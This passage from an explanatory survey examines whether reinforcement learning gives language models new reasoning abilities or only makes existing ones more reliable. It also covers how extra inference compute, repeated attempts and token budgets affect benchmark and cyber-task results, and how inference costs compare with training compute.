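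In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and used another language model to check the reasoning in each attempt several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because the contest took place after the base model's training data ended.

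Wen and colleagues prove that rewarding only correct answers still improves the reasoning whenever sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. In an invented example, sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time, flawed reasoning succeeds 30% of the time, and a fifth of the rollouts are sound. The average reward is then 0.42. In a large group, sound rollouts have an average advantage of +0.97 and flawed ones −0.24, so training makes sound reasoning more common. If a bad shortcut works more often than sound reasoning, the same update reinforces the shortcut.

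Lucky answers can't account for all of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing. The model that checked the reasoning for the stricter measure had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output, so it may favour the style of reasoning that reinforcement learning produces. Wen and colleagues also found no improvement on Minerva, and little on easier benchmarks that the base model could solve in a few attempts.

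### Longer and more varied training

Many of the models in these comparisons trained briefly and on one subject. In *ProRL*, a 2025 paper, Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's group suspected that earlier experiments had stopped before real exploration could begin. Liu's group found new reasoning patterns after training, but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

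A much larger experiment followed in July 2026. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters and tracked pass@1024 during training. They found that pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call these phases "discovery" and "sharpening". The early rise contradicts the idea that reinforcement learning can only narrow the range of problems a model can solve, though after that, training mostly improved reliability.

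A steady or falling average can also hide real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that a base model failed in all of 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell. Some of the apparent gains may be chance, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. In a second experiment, which avoids this difficulty, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's when the updates came only from problems with no successes in eight rollouts. Presumably later attempts at these problems sometimes succeeded, because the model learns nothing from a group of identical failures. Updates from easier problems tended to lower pass@256. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues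 observed therefore seems to depend partly on which problems the developer trains on.

### Combining known skills

Public benchmarks are poorly suited to testing for new skills, because nobody outside the developer knows what the base model was trained on. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing 25 functions that transform a string of characters, for instance by reordering it, and giving them meaningless names such as func_16. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned what each function does. In a second stage, it was given only the names and had to predict the result of applying one function to the output of another. The test used functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

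| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | about 5% or less |
| Imitation of correct rollouts on pairs | 15% | under 3% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model that practised only single functions got about 90% of them right. If it could chain them, its accuracy would have been about 81% on two functions and 73% on three. Its actual scores were far lower, so it lacked the ability to combine functions. Reinforcement learning on pairs supplied much of that ability, which then extended to chains longer than any in training. It also carried over to number puzzles once the model had learned the basic skills they require.

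Yuan and colleagues also explain why ordinary benchmarks can miss such learning. Training substantially raised pass@k on problems that the base model almost never solved, but only made success more frequent on those it already solved well given enough attempts. Averaging over both kinds can create what they call a "reranking illusion", the impression that training only reshuffles existing solutions.

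Other experiments also indicate that models learn to combine skills only when the training tasks require it. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems joined in pairs raised accuracy on problems joined in threes from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practice on the separate skills does not reliably improve performance on combined tasks.

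It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills without earlier examples of combining them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve chains of three to five algebra problems through reinforcement learning only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples they did not improve, even though they had the separate skills. This seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible explanation is that their Llama model had been trained on a lot of computer code, where one function is often applied to the output of another.

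RL training also generalizes only partly to new combinations of skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, 2025) studied a puzzle in which the model builds an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. Training carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to unfamiliar arrangements of the steps, but some arrangements remained difficult even when they had no more levels of nesting than others the model could handle. *OMEGA* found that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a new kind of strategy.

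In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give the best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new strategies. They pretrained a small model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model began to merge several rewriting steps into one valid shortcut, and reused these shortcuts on new problems. It solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. When they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits, it found short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found within 1,024 attempts before training.

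### How pretraining sets the limit

Knowing what was in the pretraining data helps explain the conflicting results. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models entirely on artificial arithmetic stories. They pretrained the models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky answers.

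On problems within the range of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged. Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern on many public benchmarks. On problems longer than those in pretraining, reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42%. The base model sometimes solved problems of this length, so training had successes to reinforce. Training on problems far beyond the base model's range did not produce such gains.

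Zhang and colleagues also varied how much pretraining text used a second setting for the stories, such as a school instead of a zoo. When that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, later reinforcement learning could not carry the model's reasoning over to it. With 1%, the model could solve even the longest problems in that setting after reinforcement learning. Splitting a fixed amount of compute between midtraining and reinforcement learning improved results on the hardest problems by 10.8% compared with reinforcement learning alone.

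These models had only 100 million parameters, but the trillion-parameter experiment supports the same conclusion. Tang and colleagues describe the knowledge from pretraining as a "rigid upper bound" and say that reinforcement learning cannot invent mathematical concepts missing from it. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that new strategies appeared only when pretraining had organised the basic skills into procedures that could later be shortened.

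### Gains from random rewards

The base model can contribute so much that some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 at random. On MATH-500, a 500-question version of the MATH benchmark, the model's score rose by 21.4 points from 49.4. Correct rewards added 29.1 points, and rewarding a chosen wrong answer added 24.1.

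Most Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse under random rewards. Even for Qwen, the effect was much smaller on the 2025 AIME, where correct rewards had a clear advantage and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Random rewards would have no effect on average if every update counted equally. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace the gain to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far an update can change a probability. If a token has a probability of 0.85 and the limit is 20% in either direction, the upper limit is 1.02. No probability can reach that, so clipping never blocks increases, but it does block decreases below 0.68. Over many random updates, behaviour that was already common becomes more common.

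This model often wrote Python code while reasoning, even though it could not run the code. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Using code in every answer would raise the score by 11.5 points if those rates stayed the same, so the increased use of code explains only about half of the 21.4-point gain.

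Memorised test questions may explain some of the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the random-reward gains on Qwen and attributes them to test questions leaked into its training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds no noticeable gain on LiveMathBench, a benchmark chosen to avoid such leaks.

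Contamination can't be the whole explanation either. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a Llama model also benefited from uninformative rewards, though on only two kinds of task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts began with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Since the rewards carried no information in either case, the instruction must have drawn out behaviour that the model already had.

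A random reward cannot teach mathematics, so the entire 21.4-point gain came from what the model had learned in pretraining. A 25-point gain from reinforcement learning on the same model and benchmark may therefore reflect very little new learning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu propose that a trained model should at least beat the base model when the base model's prompt contains a few worked examples, which requires no training. But correct rewards did much better than random ones on tests the model could not have memorised, so the gains from random rewards don't show that correct rewards teach nothing.

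### Fifty steps in a row

Even if reinforcement learning only made models more reliable, the effect on long tasks could look like a new ability. Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all go right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). At 99% per step, it finishes 60.5% of the time.

The weaker model's pass@1024 is over 99%, so by that measure it could already do the task. But it would need about 180 attempts to match the stronger model's chance of succeeding in one, and somebody would have to recognise the successful attempt. Some tasks, such as negotiating a contract or repairing a live database, may allow only one attempt.

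On a 200-step task, the stronger model succeeds 13% of the time and the weaker one about once in 1.4 billion attempts. No realistic test would show the weaker model succeeding, even though the two models still differ only in reliability, and by the same amount as before. On a long enough task, greater reliability at each step lets a model reach solutions that the base model would never reach in practice.

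The calculation overstates the difficulty of real tasks, because a model can correct some of its mistakes and errors at different steps are rarely independent. It still shows why results on a short mathematics problem with 256 attempts allowed are a poor guide to what training adds for an agent that works for hours.

### Facts, definitions and credit

Part of the dispute is factual. Researchers still disagree about how many of a base model's correct answers come from sound reasoning, and whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills without seeing examples of them combined. Most of the experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

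Much of the remaining question depends on what "ability" means. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that the trained model produced solutions within 16 attempts that were rare in 1,024 attempts before training. This is a gain in reliability if any success by the base model counts as ability, but most of those solutions are new if the base model is allowed only 100 attempts. Tang and colleagues describe a single result both ways, saying that early training expanded the limits of the model's reasoning and that it unlocked patterns dormant since pretraining.

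How people define ability affects how much of a model's progress they credit to each stage of training. Pretraining gets most of the credit for results on familiar mathematics if ability means succeeding at least once in many attempts, but reinforcement learning gets much more if it means succeeding on the first attempt.

Even with an agreed definition, the contributions of pretraining and reinforcement learning can't simply be separated, because each makes the other more valuable. In an invented example, reinforcement learning raises a weak base model's score from 10 to 20 and a strong base model's score from 20 to 60. Going from the weak base model to the strong model with reinforcement learning adds 50 points. If the better base model is counted first, pretraining accounts for 10 of those points and reinforcement learning for 40, but the figures are reversed if reinforcement learning is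 counted first.

Tang and colleagues' results show the same interaction on a real benchmark. They gave two base models the same reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, the trillion-parameter model reached 89.1% after 3,600 steps, while the 104-billion-parameter model had reached 71.7% after 5,200.

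## What extra compute at inference time buys

Pretraining and reinforcement learning both end before a customer gives the model a task. After that, the result still depends on how much compute the model may use, and the user can raise that amount without further training. There are several ways to spend more:

- The model writes a longer chain of thought. Each step can build on earlier ones, and the model can correct a mistake before it answers.
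- The model makes many independent attempts at the same task. A vote, a program or a second model then picks one of the answers.
- A scoring model guides a search. It rates partial solutions, and the software extends the most promising ones and abandons the others.
- The model works as an agent. It runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, and it can try again when something fails. Several agents can also share a task and exchange messages.

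A long chain of thought is *serial* computation, because each token depends on the ones before it, while independent attempts are *parallel* computation. Guided search and teams of agents combine the two.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, also shows how much a user gains from repeated attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%.

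The formula applies to a single task, and using it with an average success rate over many tasks can be misleading. In a hypothetical benchmark, half the tasks have p = 0.02 and the other half have p = 0. A single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average, as before. But 100 attempts per task solve only 43% of the tasks, and no number of attempts can solve more than 50%.

On real benchmarks, the success rate per attempt, p, usually varies widely from task to task. Suppose a benchmark has four equal groups of tasks, with success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The share of tasks solved at least once is 19% after 10 attempts, 43% after 100, 68% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts makes another group likely to be solved, so the score rises in a nearly straight line when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

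Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found such lines in several kinds of task. They called a benchmark's average pass@k its *coverage* and fitted it with exp(a × k^b), where a and b are constants for each model and benchmark. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of problems in one attempt and 56% in 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt with OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

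Repeated attempts did not help on some tasks. Eight models from the Pythia family, which were trained on less code, failed every problem in a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

### Recognising a right answer

Coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, is useful only if someone can pick out the successful attempt. In software, tests can often do this. For mathematics problems without a checking program, Brown and colleagues tried a vote among the answers, a reward model that scored each solution, and a vote weighted by those scores. When they increased the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH problems rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of the three selection methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

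Voting eventually stops improving accuracy because it settles on the model's most common answer, and extra attempts don't change which answer that is. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its most frequent wrong answer 25% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always be right. If those figures are 20% and 30%, it will almost always be wrong.

A checker has a different problem when right answers are rare. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then:

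- p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a model answers correctly on 1% of attempts, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Only about half of the accepted answers are then correct. If the model answers correctly on 0.1% of attempts, the share falls to 9%. More attempts don't raise this share, because the numbers of correct and wrong accepted answers grow in the same proportion.

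Automated tests can also give wrong results. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results for the same solution. They also checked 122 programming contest problems and found that solutions listed as correct failed the tests for 35 of them.

Newer models can do some of the checking themselves. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models could submit up to 999 answers to each task. In one version of the experiment they learned whether each answer was right, and in the other only that it had been saved.

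On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, resubmission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no significant difference to the final success rate on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, or TerminalBench, a test of command-line work. The models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam but could run code on the other three benchmarks, which probably let them find many of their own errors.

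The gains without feedback are still somewhat overstated, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right. When they scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A budget of 100,000 tokens allows one attempt of 100,000 tokens or ten of 10,000. If a solution needs 30,000 tokens of connected work, all ten short attempts will fail. But if the model settles on a wrong approach early, a long attempt may spend the whole budget on it, while a fresh attempt gives the model another chance to choose a better one.

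In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues compared ways to use extra inference-time compute on MATH problems with a version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained the model to revise its own answers and trained a scoring model to predict whether each step of a solution would lead to the right result. On easier problems, where the first draft was usually close, successive revisions tended to work better than independent attempts. Harder problems benefited more from fresh attempts or guided search, which could explore different approaches.

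Snell and colleagues got better results than *best-of-N* with about a quarter of the compute by choosing the inference-time method to suit each problem's difficulty. Best-of-N generates N independent answers and keeps the one with the highest score. However, they estimated difficulty from 2,048 sample answers per problem and left the compute for those samples out of the comparison.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. The table gives the average success rates of the six models at the largest budget tested:

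| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One attempt | Ten attempts | Budget at which ten attempts overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

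On the first three benchmarks, the model uses tools over many steps, and splitting the budget among several attempts helps only when each attempt gets enough to finish the task. The other two benchmarks consist of questions that need much less work. Their large gains are also the hardest to use in practice, because ten attempts count as a success in the table if any one of them is good, and a patient asking for medical advice has no reliable way to tell which one that is.

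Newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the six did worse with ten attempts than with one, though that result is based on only 12 problems.

### Success against budget in 2026

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much the models improved with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Their budgets count all input and output tokens, which is partly why the numbers are so large.

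| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, with standard deviations almost as large as the averages. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small because the usual budgets are already generous. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens.

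Some of the largest effects are in computer security. In AISI's suite of short hacking tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimates a model's *80% time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

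Extra compute at inference time helps partly because longer tasks require more steps. AISI looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 289 security and software tasks. Tasks that took people ten times as long needed 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, however capable the model is. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

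With a token budget 20 times as large, the horizon grew only sevenfold. If tokens were the only limit, it would have grown at least 20-fold, so something else must also limit the models, such as mistakes that the agent never fixes.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared seven models on two simulated attacks, The Last Ones and one other. Performance rose steadily with each tenfold increase in tokens, and going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved it by up to 59%, with no plateau. In McFadyen and colleagues' later data, however, two of five models leveled off on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early in the attack, and the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview leveled off after completing most of the steps.

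### The attack on HAWK

A developer can also spend a large budget on one problem. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on it in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

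Several agents worked on the problem together. They could read published research, run calculations and message each other. A researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography occasionally guided them, mostly on keeping track of ideas and choosing software.

HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack easier, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find. One agent considered this approach and rejected it as infeasible, but a second agent made it work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

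The agents could check the result by running the code. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary published on a cryptography blog, the code took a few hours to break a weakened version of HAWK that its designers had published as a challenge. The commentary describes the attack as an extension of well-known tools that involves no fundamentally new mathematics.

A second result, which also cost about $100,000, was much harder to check. Claude improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. The attack needs far too much data for anyone to carry out, so researchers had to verify the argument itself. Claude found the improved attack in about a week and wrote a billion tokens in all. Two researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that it was correct.

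These results do not show how much of the success came from the budget, because Anthropic did not report what the same model achieves for $1,000 or what an older model achieves for $100,000. Anthropic does say that language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier, which suggests that the budget alone would not have been enough.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

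*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much extra inference compute a model trained with less compute needs to match a stronger one. It used programs that play Hex, a two-player board game. The programs were based on AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before each turn. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program could use about 15 times less compute during play and still play equally well.

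Jones had expected that much less compute during play would be needed to substitute for training. His suggested explanation is that a search has to find a good move only for the current position, whereas training has to improve play across every position that might arise.

Training compute can replace search only until the search has shrunk to a single position, because then nothing is left to cut. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) extended the Hex experiments and also found that the range over which one kind of compute could replace the other shrank to nothing as programs approached perfect play.

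They also estimated exchange rates for language models, relative to models such as GPT-4:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts or very particular skills | 10–100× | about 10× |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | 100–1,000× | about 100× |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000–1,000,000× | 1,000–10,000× |

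The last row applies to problems such as writing code that must pass automatic tests. Combining methods usually saves less than the sum of their separate savings, because two methods often help in the same way. For example, a model that already reasons at length and corrects its errors may gain less from repeated attempts.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the rate against reasoning models. One group of models needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while a group with about ten times as much training compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of only about 14, close to the rate for Hex.

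Compute depends on model size as well as the number of tokens. If the models with more training had three times as many parameters, each of their tokens would take three times as much computation, and the ratio in compute would be about 5. The groups also contain models from different developers and dates, so factors other than training compute may explain some of the gap.

An exchange rate holds only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off as tokens increased in every period of model releases, although newer models' scores usually levelled off at higher token counts. The rate also differs between tasks. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger had about nine times as much training compute. The larger model gained about five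 times as many points per extra token as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on another benchmark, tau2-bench.

Extra inference compute can let a small model beat a much larger one when the small model can already solve the problems some of the time. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, given enough compute and a well-chosen method, beat a model with 405 billion on MATH-500. Snell and colleagues compared a small model with one about 14 times as large, at equal total compute. Extra inference often won on easy and intermediate questions, but it helped very little on the hardest ones, where a larger model was the better use of compute. Extra inference also can't help a small model recall a fact it never learned.

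### A cost that recurs with every use

A developer pays for training once, but inference costs money every time the model does a task. In a hypothetical example, a company can either spend $100 million training a model that answers a question for 1 cent, or spend $10 million on a weaker model that reaches the same quality by thinking longer, at 15 cents per answer. The weaker model saves $90 million in training but costs 14 cents more per answer, so it becomes more expensive overall after about 640 million answers.

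Toby Ord argues that the cost of inference will be a lasting burden. He thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs, so users must pay for those outputs to get the benefit. Having more customers spreads out the cost of training but doesn't reduce the cost of generating each answer.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord looked for signs of this in data from METR, which tests AI agents. He divided the cost of running an agent by the hours a person would need for the same work. At each agent's most economical task length, the hourly cost ranged from $0.40 for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near the longest tasks each agent could manage, the hourly cost rose to $13 for Grok 4 and $350 for o3.

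Agents that could handle longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. Ord sees this as moderate evidence that part of the progress in METR's results comes from spending more. He warns that the OpenAI figures may be several times too high, because METR estimated them from the price of an older model. The sample was also small, and all its models date from 2025 or earlier.

### The falling price of a fixed ability

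Denain, in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that new abilities can be expensive at first but doubts that they stay expensive. He estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by 5–10× a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

The fall has several causes. Developers can distill a large model into a smaller one and train models to reason more concisely. Better software and newer chips reduce the cost of each token.

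Denain's main example is FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. It used almost 9 times fewer tokens, but each one cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. This is equivalent to a fall of about 5× a year, the slower end of his range.

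Denain cautions that models below a certain size may never become good general agents, which would limit how far the price can fall. Denain adds that heavily distilled models do especially well on benchmarks but seem less dependable on unfamiliar tasks, so the measured fall in price may be larger than the real one.

Other estimates are much higher and very uncertain. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a broad index of benchmarks fell by a median of 73× a year. Giving more weight to the more precise trends raised the estimate to 32,000×, but this dropped to 27× after excluding one score level distorted by the very expensive o1.

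Ord looks at the cost of the newest abilities when they first appear, while Denain estimates how the cost of a single ability falls over time. A company that automates a task and keeps doing the same work will see its bill fall quickly. If it moves every year to harder tasks that need ten times as much computation, and prices fall 5–10× a year, its bill will at best stay the same and at worst double each year.

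## How much of the gain from reinforcement learning is longer thinking

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score by teaching it to give better answers of the same length or to make good use of a much longer chain of thought. The second makes the model more expensive to use, because users pay for the extra length with every answer.

### Separating the two gains

Toby Ord estimated the size of each gain by comparing two Anthropic models that Epoch AI had tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a reasoning model. Ord assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not. His method has three steps:

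1. Plot the reasoning model's scores against the length of its answers in tokens, with length on a logarithmic axis, and draw a straight line through the points.
2. Read the line at the length of the older model's answers. The difference between this score and the older model's actual score is the gain at equal length.
3. Count the rest of the reasoning model's lead, up to its longest answers, as the gain from length.

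| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from greater length (points) | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord reports that the longest chains of thought in his main example were about 30 times as long as the older model's answers. At a fixed price per token, the answers that achieved the best scores therefore cost about 30 times as much.

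Epoch AI's researchers had used the same data to suggest a roughly even split. They measured the effect of training by comparing the older model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode off. But even then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as much, so their figure for training includes some of the effect of length. On the AIME-style questions, where scores rose about 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens, doubling the length would add about 9 points by itself.

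Ord calls the older model a base model, but it had already been through post-training. His figures therefore show what the later training added and leave out anything earlier reinforcement learning contributed. If Anthropic also improved the pretraining between the two models, the gain from reinforcement learning at equal length would be even smaller than he estimates.

The split depends on whether training or length is added first. Ord adds training first, which credits training with 6 of the 34 points gained on MATH and length with 28, or 82%. If the older model would have gained only 4 points from writing 30 times as much (an invented figure), adding length first would credit length with 4 points and training with 30. The split therefore doesn't show that 82% of the gain was available without reinforcement learning. Ord's order is right for a question about cost, because it shows how much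 of the improvement a user loses by refusing to pay for long answers.

### The slopes of OpenAI's charts

To see the effect of ten or a hundred times as much reinforcement learning, Ord used two charts that OpenAI published with o1, because comparing two models doesn't show this. Both charts show accuracy on the AIME, one as reinforcement learning continues and the other as the model uses more compute on each question. Their horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100.

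| Increase in compute | Accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100× more inference compute | about 20% to 80% | 30 |
| 100× more reinforcement learning | about 33% to 66% | 16.5 |

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves performance about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference compute (100×), and Ord estimates that it would take four in reinforcement learning compute (10,000×).

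The exact figure depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Extending a straight line through the rounded accuracies gives about 4,300×. A logistic curve, which flattens near 0% and 100%, gives about 11,000×.

OpenAI's later chart for o3 uses another version of the AIME and covers a wider range. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, or about 15.5 points per tenfold increase. A separate chart shows o3 matching o1 with about a third of the tokens. OpenAI had given o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, so a tenfold increase in training had about the same effect as a threefold increase in inference.

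Ord found the same threefold difference between o3 and GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench. He says this would be consistent with another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. But he infers that increase from the pattern itself, so the comparison can't confirm his estimate.

Ord also compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last, and he considers this equivalent to 1,000 times as much inference. Squaring that figure gives the equivalent increase in reinforcement learning, 1,000,000×. This estimate is much less certain than the 10,000× figure. Under Jones's exchange rate for the board game Hex, a hundredfold increase in training is equivalent to 225× in inference, and so to about 50,000× in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's range for reasoning tasks gives between 10,000× and 1,000,000× in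 reinforcement learning.

### Why the early increases were nearly free

If reinforcement learning scales so poorly, why did developers gain so much from it? They began with very little, so they could multiply it many times before it affected the total cost of training. The table counts pretraining as 1 unit of compute:

| Reinforcement learning before | After a tenfold increase | Total training compute | Growth of the total |
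|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8× |
| 1 | 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5× |
| 10 | 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2× |

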